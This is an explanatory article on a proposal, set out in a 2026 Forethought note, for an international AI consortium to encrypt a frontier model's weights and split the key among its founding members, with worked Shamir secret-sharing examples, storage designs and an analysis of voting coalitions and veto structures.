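# Sharing encrypted parts of a frontier AI model's weights among the members of a consortium

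## What the proposal is and what it is meant to prevent

A frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, consists mainly of a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has that file and its code can run the model. If several countries build such a model together, they must decide who keeps the file and who may open it. One proposal is to encrypt the file and give each member of the consortium a part of it, or a part of the decryption key. No member could then take the model alone, and an agreed number of members would have to consent before anyone could decrypt the file.

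No consortium is publicly known to share encrypted parts of a frontier model's weights among its members. The clearest version of the proposal is a few lines in a research note from January 2026. The techniques behind it are older, and other fields already use some of them.

### Weights, and why a copy is enough

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as the parameters a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. Training sets their values by repeatedly running the model on examples, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly. To run the trained model, a computer combines the user's input with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions.

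*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, points out that weights are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and that an attacker who obtains them can exploit the model for their own use. The attacker avoids the cost of training, which is the expensive part, and pays only to run the model. Access to weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

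Someone who has a copy of the weights can also keep using it. A company that offers a model over the internet can close a customer's account, but it cannot cut off access to a file on someone else's machine. Developers cannot recall weights after releasing them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and anyone who has downloaded them can study, change and run them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that holders can pass the model on without the developer seeing it. Both works are about developers who publish weights on purpose, but the same points apply to a thief or a consortium member that leaves with a copy.

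A model's size gives its weights a little protection against theft. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each makes a two-terabyte file, which fits on a disk that a person can carry and takes under half an hour to send over a ten-gigabit network line. The AI company Anthropic tries to make size more of an obstacle by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. At one megabit per second, the same file would take about six months to send, which leaves plenty of time to notice. When Anthropic described this measure in 2025, it still expected to reach sufficiently low limits only "over time". The measure works against an intruder who has to send data out through a network that someone else controls, but a government with power over the data centre could lift the limit or carry out the disks.

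### The security clause in the Forethought note

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the proposal in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. He sketches a project, run by a coalition of mostly democratic countries, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He models the project on Intelsat, which began as an intergovernmental organisation for communications satellites.

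The note's information security measures include encrypting the model's weights and distributing parts to each founding member, so that nobody could decrypt the weights unless two-thirds of the founding members agreed. The note proposes this only "if technically feasible". The note also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as MacAskill's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), where a footnote gives Shamir's secret sharing as an example of a suitable method. This technique from 1979 divides a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them recovers it. The note gives no further engineering details for the weights. Its appendix, a plain-English draft of the founding treaty, defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal even with a state-level cyberattack, but has no article on encrypting or dividing the weights.

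MacAskill proposes encryption to guard against "defection by the US", for example by taking full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI. Half of the project's computing power would be on US territory, and the United States would hold a majority of the votes, so it would be the member best placed to take the AGI for itself. He separately asks for very strong information security across the whole project, so that non-member states cannot steal the weights and unsafely build more advanced systems from them.

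The proposal would also equip the data centres with kill switches within reach of the leadership of every founding member, again to guard against US defection. In a footnote, MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this and offers a milder variant in which each founding member owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. He does not express the same doubt about the encrypted weights, although a working weight-sharing scheme would constrain the United States in much the same way.

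He does hedge the proposal as a whole. He says the note is closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and does not currently plan to continue this research. Since first writing it, he has also become less sure that an international AGI project is desirable at all. He now thinks it more likely that an "intelligence explosion" driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. The clause is best read as describing something a coalition might want but that has not yet been designed.

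*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an alternative to dividing the weights, in which a multinational project securely transfers them whole to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country. These could then adapt the model and offer access to it at home. This spreads the benefits without waiting for a quorum, but it also gives every participating country an opportunity to keep a working copy.

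### Consent to every use

The idea of putting one model under several parties' control predates the Forethought note. In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) asked whether two or more parties could train a model together so that every forward and backward pass requires each party's consent, which would give each of them a veto over all use of the model. In a forward pass, the model turns an input into an output. In a backward pass, which happens only in training, the computer uses the error to work out how to change the weights.

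In one example, two parties, Alice and Bob, split a neural network between them. The network consists of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. To train the model, Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the result to Bob. He finishes the calculation, compares the output with the right answer and sends back the information Alice needs to correct her layer. Neither can run or train the whole model without the other, unless one of them rebuilds the missing part.

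Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, approach the idea through privacy. They begin with what they call the copy problem, which is that whoever receives information gains control over its use, and usually no technical barrier stops them from passing it on. Giving the information to a trusted overseer creates another problem, because the overseer then knows more than anyone and needs watching too. They propose instead to spread control over several parties by technical means, which they compare to a safety-deposit box that needs more than one key. One reason they give for governing a model this way is that actors who have pooled data, computing power or talent may want to be sure that they share in the profits. They also suggest that a firm could give an outside party a say over its model to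 prove that it complies with a law or norm.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) gives the strict definition of shared model governance, under which training or inference (running a trained model) can go ahead only if all parties agree. The survey mentions collaboration between state-backed institutes in different countries as a possible use. It lists shared model governance as an unsolved problem and calls for proofs of concept.

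The Forethought clause is looser in two ways. It requires the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, while Martic and colleagues and the 2024 survey require everyone's. More importantly, it requires consent to decrypt the weights but doesn't cover how they are used afterwards. If decryption leaves a readable file on a member's computers, that member can keep using the model without asking again. Requiring consent for every use would take a way to run the model without giving any single member the complete weights.

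### Shares, shards and fragments

The word "parts" in the clause could mean several things, and the security of the scheme depends on which. In a toy example, the model has four weights, 3, 8, 1 and 6, and the consortium has three members, A, B and C.

The simplest approach is to hand out the weights themselves. A receives 3 and 8, B receives 1, and C receives 6. Each piece is a shard, a readable subset of the model's parameters, like the layers that Alice and Bob hold. A can read half of the model and could try to recover the rest by retraining, which Martic and colleagues call model completion.

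Alternatively the members encrypt first. Let the weight key be 7, and let encryption mean adding the key to each weight and keeping only the last digit. The file 3, 8, 1, 6 becomes 0, 5, 8, 3. If A receives 0 and 5, B receives 8 and C receives 3, each holds a fragment, a piece of the encrypted file that is unreadable without the weight key. (With this toy cipher A could simply try all ten keys. A real key is far too long to guess.)

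The members could split the key, 7, into three shares, 2, 9 and 6. The shares add up to 17, and the last digit of that sum is the key. A and B together know 2 and 9, but C's share could be any digit from 0 to 9, so they still can't rule out any value of the key. All three members have to cooperate to recover it here. Shamir's method can lower that threshold, for example to any two of three, and fewer members than the threshold still learn nothing about the key.

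| Piece | What its holder can read | What it takes to get the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Shard | Its own portion of the weights | All the shards, or some of them and enough retraining to replace the rest |
| Fragment | Nothing without the weight key | Every fragment and the weight key |
| Share of the weight key | Nothing about the key while below the threshold | Enough shares to meet the threshold, and the encrypted file |

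Read literally, the Forethought clause describes a project that encrypts the weights and distributes them in fragments. But if each founding member holds the only copy of a different fragment, the file is incomplete whenever one member is absent, so a two-thirds rule cannot work. The rule needs threshold shares somewhere, and the footnote on Shamir's method supports this reading. Other authors use these words loosely. Reuel and colleagues, for instance, refer to an actor's "share of the parameters" when describing model splitting, where the pieces are shards.

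### Stored, running and in training

Encryption protects a model most easily while nobody is using it, because no computer needs to read the stored weights. The project can encrypt the file, destroy every readable copy and divide the key among the members. Nobody, including the owner of the disks, can then read the file until a quorum combines its shares of the key.

Weights are harder to protect while the model is running, because ordinary chips calculate with unencrypted numbers. Someone has to decrypt the file and load it into the machines' memory, and from then on whoever controls the machines may be able to copy it. A model in daily use is normally in this state. The known ways to avoid this are to calculate on weights that stay secret, to give different layers to different members, or to run the model in hardware that locks out its own operator. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems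 with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a small trial of the hardware approach, in which OpenMined, a developer of privacy technology, placed a model from Anthropic and a set of biology questions from the UK AI Safety Institute in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer. Anthropic did not see the questions, and the institute did not see the weights. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. The trial covered only one evaluation of a model owned by one company, so it did not test joint custody.

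If the project encrypts only the finished weights, the operator of the data centre may already have a slightly older version in readable form, because data centres save copies during training in case a machine fails. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way to train a model in shards so that the full set of weights never exists in one place. The method also changes the shards periodically, so that shards collected at different times do not fit together.

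In MacAskill's own example, a country seizes the data centres just after the project has created AGI. The model would probably be running there or still in training, rather than only stored as an encrypted file, so dividing the key to that file would not stop the country.

### Four adversaries

The clause is meant to guard against a host that defects. The host is the member on whose territory, or under whose legal power, the weights are being trained or used. It can send police into the building and give orders to the staff, and it already has the chips to run the model. It lacks only a readable copy of the weights, so the scheme has to keep the host from getting one, even though the host has the best physical access to the weights.

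Members could collude by pooling their parts outside the agreed procedure. Their shares of the key reveal nothing about it until they have enough to meet the threshold. They can then reconstruct the key, even if they met in secret rather than holding a formal vote. Shards of the model's weights protect less well against collusion, because each extra shard a group obtains leaves it with less of the model to rebuild.

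An outside thief works for no member of the consortium and may be anyone from a lone hacker to a foreign intelligence service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rank attackers' capability on a five-level scale, and Forethought's draft treaty is aimed at the state-level end of such a scale. Dividing the key forces a thief who wants the stored model to break into several members' systems. But a consortium also has more people and systems to protect, and MacAskill himself lists the larger number of actors as a drawback of an international project compared with a purely American one. A thief would probably ignore the key shares if some host had the weights in readable form.

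A member may withhold consent to stop the others from using the model, or to extract a concession before they can. If every member must agree, one refusal is enough to block use of the model. Under the Forethought rule, blocking it takes more than a third of the founding members. A member that has lost its share has the same effect as one that refuses, even if its government wants to consent. Lowering the threshold for agreement makes blocking harder, but it also makes collusion easier, because fewer members need to conspire.

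## Splitting the key and the encrypted weights

MacAskill suggests nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Under a two-thirds rule, any of the 84 possible groups of six must be able to recover the weight key, while no group of five may learn anything about it.

Ordinary locks can enforce such a rule, but only with a large number of locks and keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with an older puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. The solution takes 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and everyone outside that group has a key to its lock. Each scientist therefore carries 252 keys. Nine countries with a threshold of six would need 126 locks and 56 keys each. Shamir's scheme uses arithmetic instead of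 locks, and each participant needs to keep only one number.

### Shamir's scheme

The scheme uses the fact that t points determine exactly one polynomial of degree t-1 or less, while t-1 points leave many such polynomials possible. For example, two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola (or a line, if they lie on one).

Take a threshold of three. The person who starts out with the secret, known as the dealer, draws two random numbers and builds a polynomial of degree two. The secret is its constant term and the random numbers are its other coefficients. If the secret is 42 and the dealer draws 17 and 5, the polynomial is

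f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x²

All the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means dividing each result by 97 and keeping the remainder. Any prime number will do as long as it is larger than both the secret and the number of members. The dealer gives each member the value of the polynomial at a different point:

- Member 1 receives f(1) = 42 + 17 + 5 = 64.
- Member 2 receives f(2) = 42 + 34 + 20 = 96.
- Member 3 receives f(3) = 42 + 51 + 45 = 138, which leaves 41.

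The secret is f(0), and the dealer gives that point to nobody. The dealer then destroys the polynomial.

To recover the secret, three members find the curve through their points and read off its value at zero. They don't need to work out the whole polynomial, because interpolation gives each member a multiplier that depends only on which members take part. A member's multiplier is the product, over the other participants, of the other's number divided by the difference between the other's number and the member's own. For member 1 that is 2/(2-1) times 3/(3-1), which equals 3. Members 2 and 3 get -3 and 1. The sum is

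3(64) - 3(96) + 41 = -55

and adding 97 gives 42.

A fourth member's share would be 93, the remainder when f(4) = 190 is divided by 97. If member 1 were absent, the multipliers for members 2, 3 and 4 would be 6, -8 and 3. The sum of the multiplied shares would be 6(96) - 8(41) + 3(93) = 527, which again leaves 42 after division by 97.

Suppose that members 1 and 2 collude and want to know whether the secret is 50. The polynomial 50 + 5x + 9x² also gives 64 at x = 1 and 96 at x = 2, so their shares fit that secret just as well. Exactly one polynomial fits their shares for each of the 97 possible secrets. The dealer chose the coefficients at random, so all 97 polynomials were equally likely, and the two shares give no reason to prefer one secret to another. More computing power wouldn't help them, because their shares do not contain the answer. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic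 security.

Without the modular arithmetic, a share could leak information about the secret. Member 2's share is the secret plus 2 times 17 plus 4 times 5. In ordinary whole numbers, that is the secret plus an even number, so an even share would show that the secret is even. Dividing by 97 and keeping only the remainder removes this pattern.

For a real 256-bit weight key, the dealer would use a much larger prime, or split the key into short blocks and share each one separately. A 6-of-9 rule needs a polynomial of degree five, with five random coefficients. Each share is about as long as the key. The basic scheme treats all members equally and cannot detect a false share, so it must be extended to support unequal voting power or protect against cheating.

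Shamir designed the method partly because a single copy of a key can be destroyed in one accident, while every extra copy gives a thief another target. With a 6-of-9 rule, the consortium can recover the key after losing three shares, and a thief who steals five of the remaining six learns nothing about the key.

### Why cutting up the file is not secret sharing

If the consortium cut the readable weight file into nine pieces, each member could read about 111 billion of a trillion parameters. Five members would have five-ninths of the model, whereas five shares in a 6-of-9 scheme reveal nothing. The two-thirds rule would also fail, because rebuilding the model would take all nine pieces.

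The second problem has a well-known solution called an erasure code, which lets a file survive the loss of some of its pieces. In *Efficient Dispersal of Information for Security, Load Balancing, and Fault Tolerance* (1989), Michael Rabin showed how to turn a file into n pieces, each 1/m the length of the file, so that any m of them can rebuild it.

Information dispersal can also use a polynomial, but every coefficient carries part of the file. To disperse the numbers 3 and 8 among three members, the dealer uses g(x) = 3 + 8x and hands out 11, 19 and 27. Any two members can recover the line and therefore both numbers. Since the dealer adds no random numbers, the pieces are shorter than Shamir's shares, but each one reveals something about the file. The member with 11 knows that the two numbers add up to 11 modulo 97, which cuts the possible pairs from 9,409 to 97. If it suspected that the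 file was identical to an earlier model it already had, it could also calculate what its piece would be for that model and compare the two.

Many erasure codes leak even more directly. *How to Best Share a Big Secret* (Shor, Yadgar and colleagues, 2018) describes systematic codes, which leave the original data unchanged on some storage sites and put redundant data on the others. Under a 6-of-9 rule, six members would each hold a readable sixth of the model, and the other three would hold the redundancy. Because these six pieces are shards rather than shares, the consortium has to encrypt the file before dispersing it.

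### Three designs for a two-terabyte model

Under a 6-of-9 rule the consortium has three main ways to divide the two-terabyte file of a trillion-parameter model.

The consortium could apply Shamir's scheme directly to the weights, block by block. Each member would then store a two-terabyte share, for 18 terabytes in all. No scheme with the same information-theoretic security can make the shares smaller than the secret, according to a proof by Karnin and colleagues that Aureliano, Cohen and D'Oliveira (2025) cite in *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing*. If five members pool their shares, every possible file still fits what they hold, so the sixth share must determine which file is correct. That share needs at least as many possible values as the file, so it can't be shorter.

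Eighteen terabytes of disk is a trivial expense for a frontier AI project, but random numbers are harder to supply. The dealer needs five random coefficients for every block of weights, or ten terabytes in total. True random data comes from physical noise, such as heat in a circuit, and Shor and colleagues found that generators were too slow for information-theoretic security to be practical in real storage systems. Their study concerned cloud storage, where users read and write all the time. A consortium that stores a new model every few months could wait longer for its random data.

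The dealer could instead stretch a short random seed into ten terabytes with a pseudorandom generator, but the seed would then act as a key. Anyone with the seed and a single member's share could regenerate the coefficients, subtract them and read the entire model. Krawczyk notes in *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993) that most implementations of theoretically perfect secret sharing lose perfect secrecy in a similar way. It is also lost if the dealer encrypts the shares to send them to the members, since anyone who records the transmissions could read the shares by breaking that encryption.

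A second design encrypts the weights, splits only the key among the members, and gives each member a full copy of the encrypted file. The copies again total 18 terabytes, plus 32 bytes per member for the key shares. Shamir's scheme still protects the key against any amount of computing power, but the weights are now only as safe as the cipher. Trying every 256-bit key would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts, so the realistic dangers are a flaw in the cipher or a leak of the key. In return, the consortium could lose eight of the nine copies and still recover the weights, provided that six key shares survived.

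Krawczyk's design keeps the key sharing but disperses the file. It has four steps:

1. The dealer encrypts the file with a fresh random key.
2. The dealer turns the encrypted file into nine fragments with an erasure code, so that any six rebuild it.
3. The dealer splits the key into nine shares with Shamir's scheme, also with a threshold of six.
4. Each member receives one fragment and, over a private channel, one key share.

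Each fragment is a sixth of the file, or about 0.33 terabytes, and the nine together take up three terabytes. Six members rebuild the encrypted file from their fragments, recover the key from their shares and decrypt the file. They need to gather two terabytes of data, compared with twelve if they had secret-shared the weights directly. Over a ten-gigabit line, the transfer takes about 27 minutes instead of 2 hours 40 minutes.

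Krawczyk proves that five members can learn nothing useful about the file from their holdings as long as the cipher is secure. If someone had a method for learning something from those holdings, they could use it to attack the cipher. They would take an encrypted file, disperse it themselves and make up five random key shares. Because these look exactly like real shares, the method would work on them too, and so break the cipher.

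Aureliano and colleagues have since found a scheme with slightly smaller shares, in which parts of the encrypted file replace the random coefficients. In their example, three participants share a 1,024-bit secret that any two can recover. Shamir's shares are 1,024 bits long, Krawczyk's are 768 and theirs are 640. They prove that no scheme of this kind can do better, under reasonable assumptions about the cipher. But the saving is in the part of the share that protects the key, so it comes to about 27 bytes per member for a two-terabyte model, and Krawczyk's design is already compact enough for a consortium.

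| Design | Stored by each member | Stored in all | What secrecy rests on, below six members | What one member can read if the key leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share the weights | 2 TB | 18 TB | Information theory, if the random data is truly random | There is no weight key to leak |
| Share the key and copy the encrypted file | 2 TB | 18 TB | Information theory for the key, the cipher for the weights | The whole model |
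| Share the key and disperse the encrypted file | 0.33 TB | 3 TB | Information theory for the key, the cipher for the weights | About a sixth of the model |

A consortium could also shrink the shares without using a cipher, if it accepted weaker secrecy. Shor and colleagues describe a version of Shamir's scheme that packs several blocks of data into each polynomial. With nine members, any six of whom can recover the model, each share could shrink to half a terabyte. Groups of one or two members would learn nothing about the weights, but groups of three to five would learn something. Krawczyk considers this kind of scheme inadequate for many purposes, because one can measure how much information has leaked but not how much it matters. That objection seems particularly strong for model weights, since nobody can say in advance which partial information would make the rest easier to rebuild.

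### If the weight key leaks

*Revisiting Shared Data Protection Against Key Exposure* (Kapusta, Rambaud and Memmi, 2019) lists many ways a key can be exposed, including faulty or deliberately weakened key-generation software, careless management, theft, bribery and coercion. Of the consortium's members, the host is best placed to use coercion.

A key is also far easier to smuggle out than a model. A limit on how fast data can leave a building that delayed the weights by six months would delay the key by less than a thousandth of a second, and a person could also write the key on a slip of paper. If every member has a full encrypted copy of the two-terabyte weights, each lacks only the 32-byte key, so such limits offer almost no protection.

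Dispersing the file leaves a second barrier if the key leaks, since each member has only one fragment, but members may be able to read the fragments they hold. *Securing Cloud Data in the New Attacker Model* (Karame, Soriente and colleagues, 2014) points out that with existing encryption methods, an attacker who has the key can decrypt whatever is stored on a single server, even if the rest of the file is elsewhere. Common ciphers encrypt a long file in small blocks, many of which can be decrypted separately with the key. With a systematic code, a leaked key would let the holders of six of the nine fragments decrypt them into shards of the model. Five of those members together could read five-sixths of the model and try to retrain the rest.

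Karame and colleagues propose a remedy called Bastion, which makes the encrypted file useless to anyone who is missing a part of it, even if they have the key. Bastion encrypts the file in the ordinary way, then mixes every block with the other blocks. In their tests, this added less than 5% overhead to encryption. Kapusta and colleagues later found a gap in the security proof. The proof assumed that pieces of an encrypted file would look random even to someone who knew the key, which is false for some of the most widely used encryption methods. They identify a condition under which Bastion is still secure, and offer a faster scheme of their own that mixes each block only with the one before it. Under their scheme, an attacker with the key and all but one of the shares learns nothing about the file.

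However, their scheme requires every share for decryption, so a consortium with a 6-of-9 rule could not use it unmodified. The consortium would have to add redundancy to the mixed file and then show that five fragments plus the key still reveal nothing. This would be worth the effort for a project worried about theft of the key, because an attacker would then need both the key and fragments from six countries.

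### What one unlocking gives away

All these designs protect only the stored model. Once six members have sent their key shares to an ordinary machine and it has reconstructed the key, whoever controls that machine can copy the key or the weights and no longer needs the quorum. The other members can withdraw their consent, destroy their shares or re-encrypt the stored file with a new key, but none of this affects a copy the operator has already made.

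Where the members reconstruct the key makes little difference. They could do it in a neutral country, on a machine they have all inspected, and send only the decrypted weights to the data centre that will run the model. The host would never see the key, but it would have the decrypted weights, which are more useful. The all-or-nothing methods would not help either, because the members have supplied everything needed for decryption.

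Shamir's paper contains an early version of the problem. He imagines a company that requires three executives to sign each cheque. Each executive has a magnetic card with a share of the company's signing key, and a device accepts any three cards, reconstructs the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir notes that the device doesn't need protection against inspection because it holds no secret information, but this is true only between signatures. The device holds the key while it signs, and a device built or altered to keep the key could sign cheques on its own from then on. The executives therefore have to trust that the device destroys the key after each signature.

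Krawczyk discusses escrow, in which several agencies hold shares of a key and can open someone's encrypted messages only by acting together. Once they have reconstructed the key, they can read every message encrypted with it, past or future. He therefore prefers to share each message separately, which is practical because the shares are short. The consortium could likewise use a new key for each version of the model, including the copies saved during training, so that unlocking one version would leave the others locked. This would be of little use if the unlocked version were the AGI that MacAskill's coalition fears losing.

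Unlocking a model once can therefore allow much more than the members intended. Suppose six members agree to unlock a new model for a week of safety tests. If the host keeps a copy, it can also deploy the model, modify it or use it to build a successor. Forethought's note makes deployment a major decision, which needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. After the tests, the host could deploy the model without that agreement and without breaking any encryption.

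If each session of use required the members' consent, they would send their key shares at the start, and the machine would run the model for an agreed time and then erase the key and the weights. If only five members sent their shares the next day, the model would stay locked. On an ordinary computer, this works only if the operator erases everything, which the other members can't verify remotely. An operator who kept a copy during the first session could run the model without the others' consent while still taking part in the votes.

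The quorum can control each session only if the operator never gets a usable copy of the weights. Protected hardware and methods for computing on the weights while they stay secret are meant to ensure this.

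## Members, votes and the quorum that unlocks the weights

A 6-of-9 rule for unlocking the weights treats the nine founding members as equals, which almost nothing else in Forethought's design does. The United States would own just over half of the project, while New Zealand might own less than 2%. The project would therefore make some decisions according to members' financial stakes, but unlocking the weights would depend only on how many countries agreed.

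### Founders, investors and outsiders

The five English-speaking founders belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance, so they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to producing advanced chips, which gives them leverage over anyone who wants to build AGI. Taiwan is left off the list to make it easier for China to join. China isn't a founder either, because Forethought's note presumes that the United States would refuse.

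Companies and other governments can become non-founding members by buying equity and accepting the rules. Countries that don't join can still be "in good standing" if they stop training frontier models. Under the draft treaty, they must also refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. In return they get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, some of the equity and a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would cut off AI-related trade with everyone else.

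The United States gets 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15%. The project reserves 10% for all countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. It sells the remaining 23% in stages to non-founding members, which helps pay for successive training runs.

Votes are allocated according to equity, except that companies get none. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. The note defends this as necessary to secure American participation and as a way to keep the project fast. A few major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or choosing the values it should follow, need wider support.

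### Counting the coalitions

Any six founders can unlock the weights, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six do not include the United States. Any four founders can keep the weights locked by refusing, because only five others remain. The Five Eyes hold five shares, so they need one of the four chip countries to reach a quorum.

These numbers are calculated as if the founders were independent of each other, which they are not. To unlock the model, the United States has to persuade five of eight governments, all of them friendly and several reliant on it for their defence. On the other hand, the eight could agree on a common position in advance. The note recommends that the non-American countries form a coalition before negotiating with Washington, so that they can act as a stronger check on it.

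If votes are instead counted by equity, the United States can block any vote that needs two-thirds, because all the other holders together have 48%. To win such a vote, it needs another 14⅔ percentage points. The other eight founders together have 15, so the United States and all eight would have 67%, which is barely enough. If the eight hold equal stakes and one of them votes no, the total falls to about 65%, and the United States needs a non-founding country to make up the difference.

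That calculation assumes that all equity counts towards the total, including equity that carries no vote. If the project counts only voting equity, the United States may not need any other member's agreement. For example, if companies buy 22 of the 23 points on sale, the voting equity comes to 78 points, and the American 52 are exactly two-thirds of it. The United States could also have more than two-thirds on the first day, when it would hold 52 of 77 points because the project would not yet have sold any equity. The note gives the United States "52% of votes", which suggests that all equity counts, but the draft treaty says only that votes are in proportion to equity. A real treaty would have to specify which equity counts.

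### Three rules that do not match

The note contains three different rules for its most important decisions. The decryption clause requires two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and doesn't count founders. The note's summary and its detailed proposal require both majorities. The following table assumes that all equity counts towards the total.

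| | Two-thirds of founders (decryption clause) | Two-thirds of votes (draft treaty) | Both (summary and proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the US block alone? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can the others act without the US? | Yes, if six of them agree | No | No |
| Can the US act against all eight other founders? | No | Yes, with 14⅔ points from other countries | No |
| Can four of the other founders block? | Yes | Only if too few other countries support the US | Yes |

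Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new model and several large non-founding countries support it, but the other eight founders object. Under the draft treaty, this majority can lawfully decide to deploy. But the objectors hold eight of the nine key shares, so the stored model stays encrypted if they withhold them. Both sides can claim a legal basis, the objectors in the decryption clause and the United States in the treaty. Enforcement is also a major decision under the treaty, so the same majority could find the objectors in breach.

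Six founders other than the United States could also deploy the model after the United States had voted no, which would break the agreement under either version of the voting rule. Together they have enough shares to unlock the model, and they could run it on the half of the computing power that is outside American territory. The clause that guards against American defection would then help these six countries defect.

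It's also unclear which rule covers unlocking the weights. Publishing them is a major decision, but decrypting them for the project's own use is not on either of the note's lists. Under the draft treaty, a simple majority decides anything not on its list, which leaves those decisions to the United States.

The mismatch matters most in daily work. Researchers need the weights to test a model, correct its faults or train its successor. These are mostly ordinary decisions, which the United States would make quickly under the note's proposal. If every session needs six founders, any four can stop the work despite the American voting majority. If the founders unlock the model once and leave it unlocked, the project can move as quickly as proposed, but the founders give up their control over the model.

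If decrypting the weights takes the consent of fewer members than the treaty requires, some members can break the treaty with their own keys. Requiring more than the treaty does lets a minority block a lawful decision. To avoid both problems, the consortium would have to write the same rule into the treaty and the key shares.

### Unequal shares

Shamir's scheme can give some members more power than others by giving them more shares. In Shamir's example of a company that signs cheques, the president would get three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. With a threshold of three shares, the president can sign a cheque alone, a vice-president needs one colleague, and ordinary executives need three people to sign together.

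Handing out key shares in proportion to equity would defeat the purpose of splitting the key among the consortium's members. Among the founders alone, the United States owns 52 of 67 points, or about 78%, so with a two-thirds threshold it could unlock the model without anyone else.

Much smaller differences in the number of shares are enough. To require the United States and any five other founders, the dealer gives the United States four shares and every other founder one, and sets the threshold at nine. The United States and five others have exactly nine shares. The United States and four others have only eight, as do the other eight founders together, so neither group can unlock the model.

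If the United States gets fewer than four shares and the threshold falls by the same number, the result is a series of weaker vetoes:

| US shares | Threshold | Others needed with the US | Others needed without the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Any five | Any six |
| 2 | 7 | Any five | Any seven |
| 3 | 8 | Any five | All eight |
| 4 | 9 | Any five | They cannot unlock it |

The United States needs five partners to unlock the weights in every row. The four versions therefore protect equally well against an American seizure of the stored model, and giving the United States a veto does not weaken that protection. The veto only changes what the allies can do when the United States refuses.

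### A veto or a deadlock

Under the original rule, which gives each member one share, six allies could unlock the model's weights without US consent, even though the United States had paid more than half the cost. Washington would find that hard to accept. A government that insists on a majority of the votes would presumably want at least a veto.

A full veto is dangerous for the allies. Suppose the United States takes over the data centres on its territory while the model is running there, and so gets a readable copy. It can then carry on alone, while the other eight members have encrypted copies they can never open and half of the project's computers with no model to run on them. Under the original rule, they could have unlocked their own copy and continued. A full veto takes away their right to act without the host in the very case the clause is about.

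Two or three American shares seem better than one or four. With three, the allies can still unlock the model if the United States defects, but only if they all agree. The United States could keep it locked by winning over or pressuring just one of them, and the accidental loss of one share would have the same effect. With two American shares, the allies can unlock the model without one of their members.

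How much a deadlock hurts depends on why the members disagree. It keeps the model locked, which is good if some of them doubt that the model is safe. Forethought's note describes even the ability to pause for a few months as hugely valuable. But it also lists bureaucracy, and falling behind competitors because of it, among the drawbacks of an international project. A consortium that can't open its best model while a rival catches up loses the lead it was founded to secure.

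### Compulsory holders and nested groups

There's a simpler way to build a full veto, which gives each member one number instead of giving the United States four. The dealer first splits the weight key into two numbers that add up to it, then shares only one of them among the allies. With the key 42 and arithmetic modulo 97, as before:

1. The dealer draws a random number, say 70, and gives it to the United States.
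2. The dealer subtracts it from the key. The result is -28, and adding 97 gives 69.
3. The dealer shares 69 among the other eight founders with Shamir's scheme and a threshold of five.

Five allies can combine their shares to recover 69. The United States adds its own number, 70, to get 139, then subtracts 97 to get the key, 42. Even all eight allies together can recover only 69, and neither they nor the United States can learn anything about the key without the other's number.

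The consortium can lose three of the allies' shares and still unlock the weights, but if the United States loses its number, nobody can replace it and the model is gone. The United States could keep several copies, or split the number again among its own institutions, so that any two of the White House, Congress and a court could supply it. Splitting the number would also prevent a president from giving the country's consent alone.

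The dealer can nest groups in the same way. Suppose the founders want to require consent from at least three of the Five Eyes and three of the four chip countries. The dealer splits the key into two numbers, then shares one among the Five Eyes and the other among the chip countries, each with a threshold of three. Unlocking the model still takes six countries, but only 40 of the 84 possible groups of six qualify. The Five Eyes can no longer unlock the model with the help of just one chip country, but any two chip countries can now block an unlocking.

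No distribution of ordinary shares can produce this rule, however cleverly the dealer chooses the numbers. Take two groups that are both able to unlock the model:

- the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea;
- the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, the Netherlands, Japan and Germany.

If South Korea and Australia change places, one group has four intelligence allies but only two chip countries, and the other has four chip countries but only two intelligence allies, so neither should be able to unlock the model. But the exchange does not change the two groups' combined number of shares. Both groups had reached the threshold before, so together they still have at least twice the threshold, and at least one of them must reach it.

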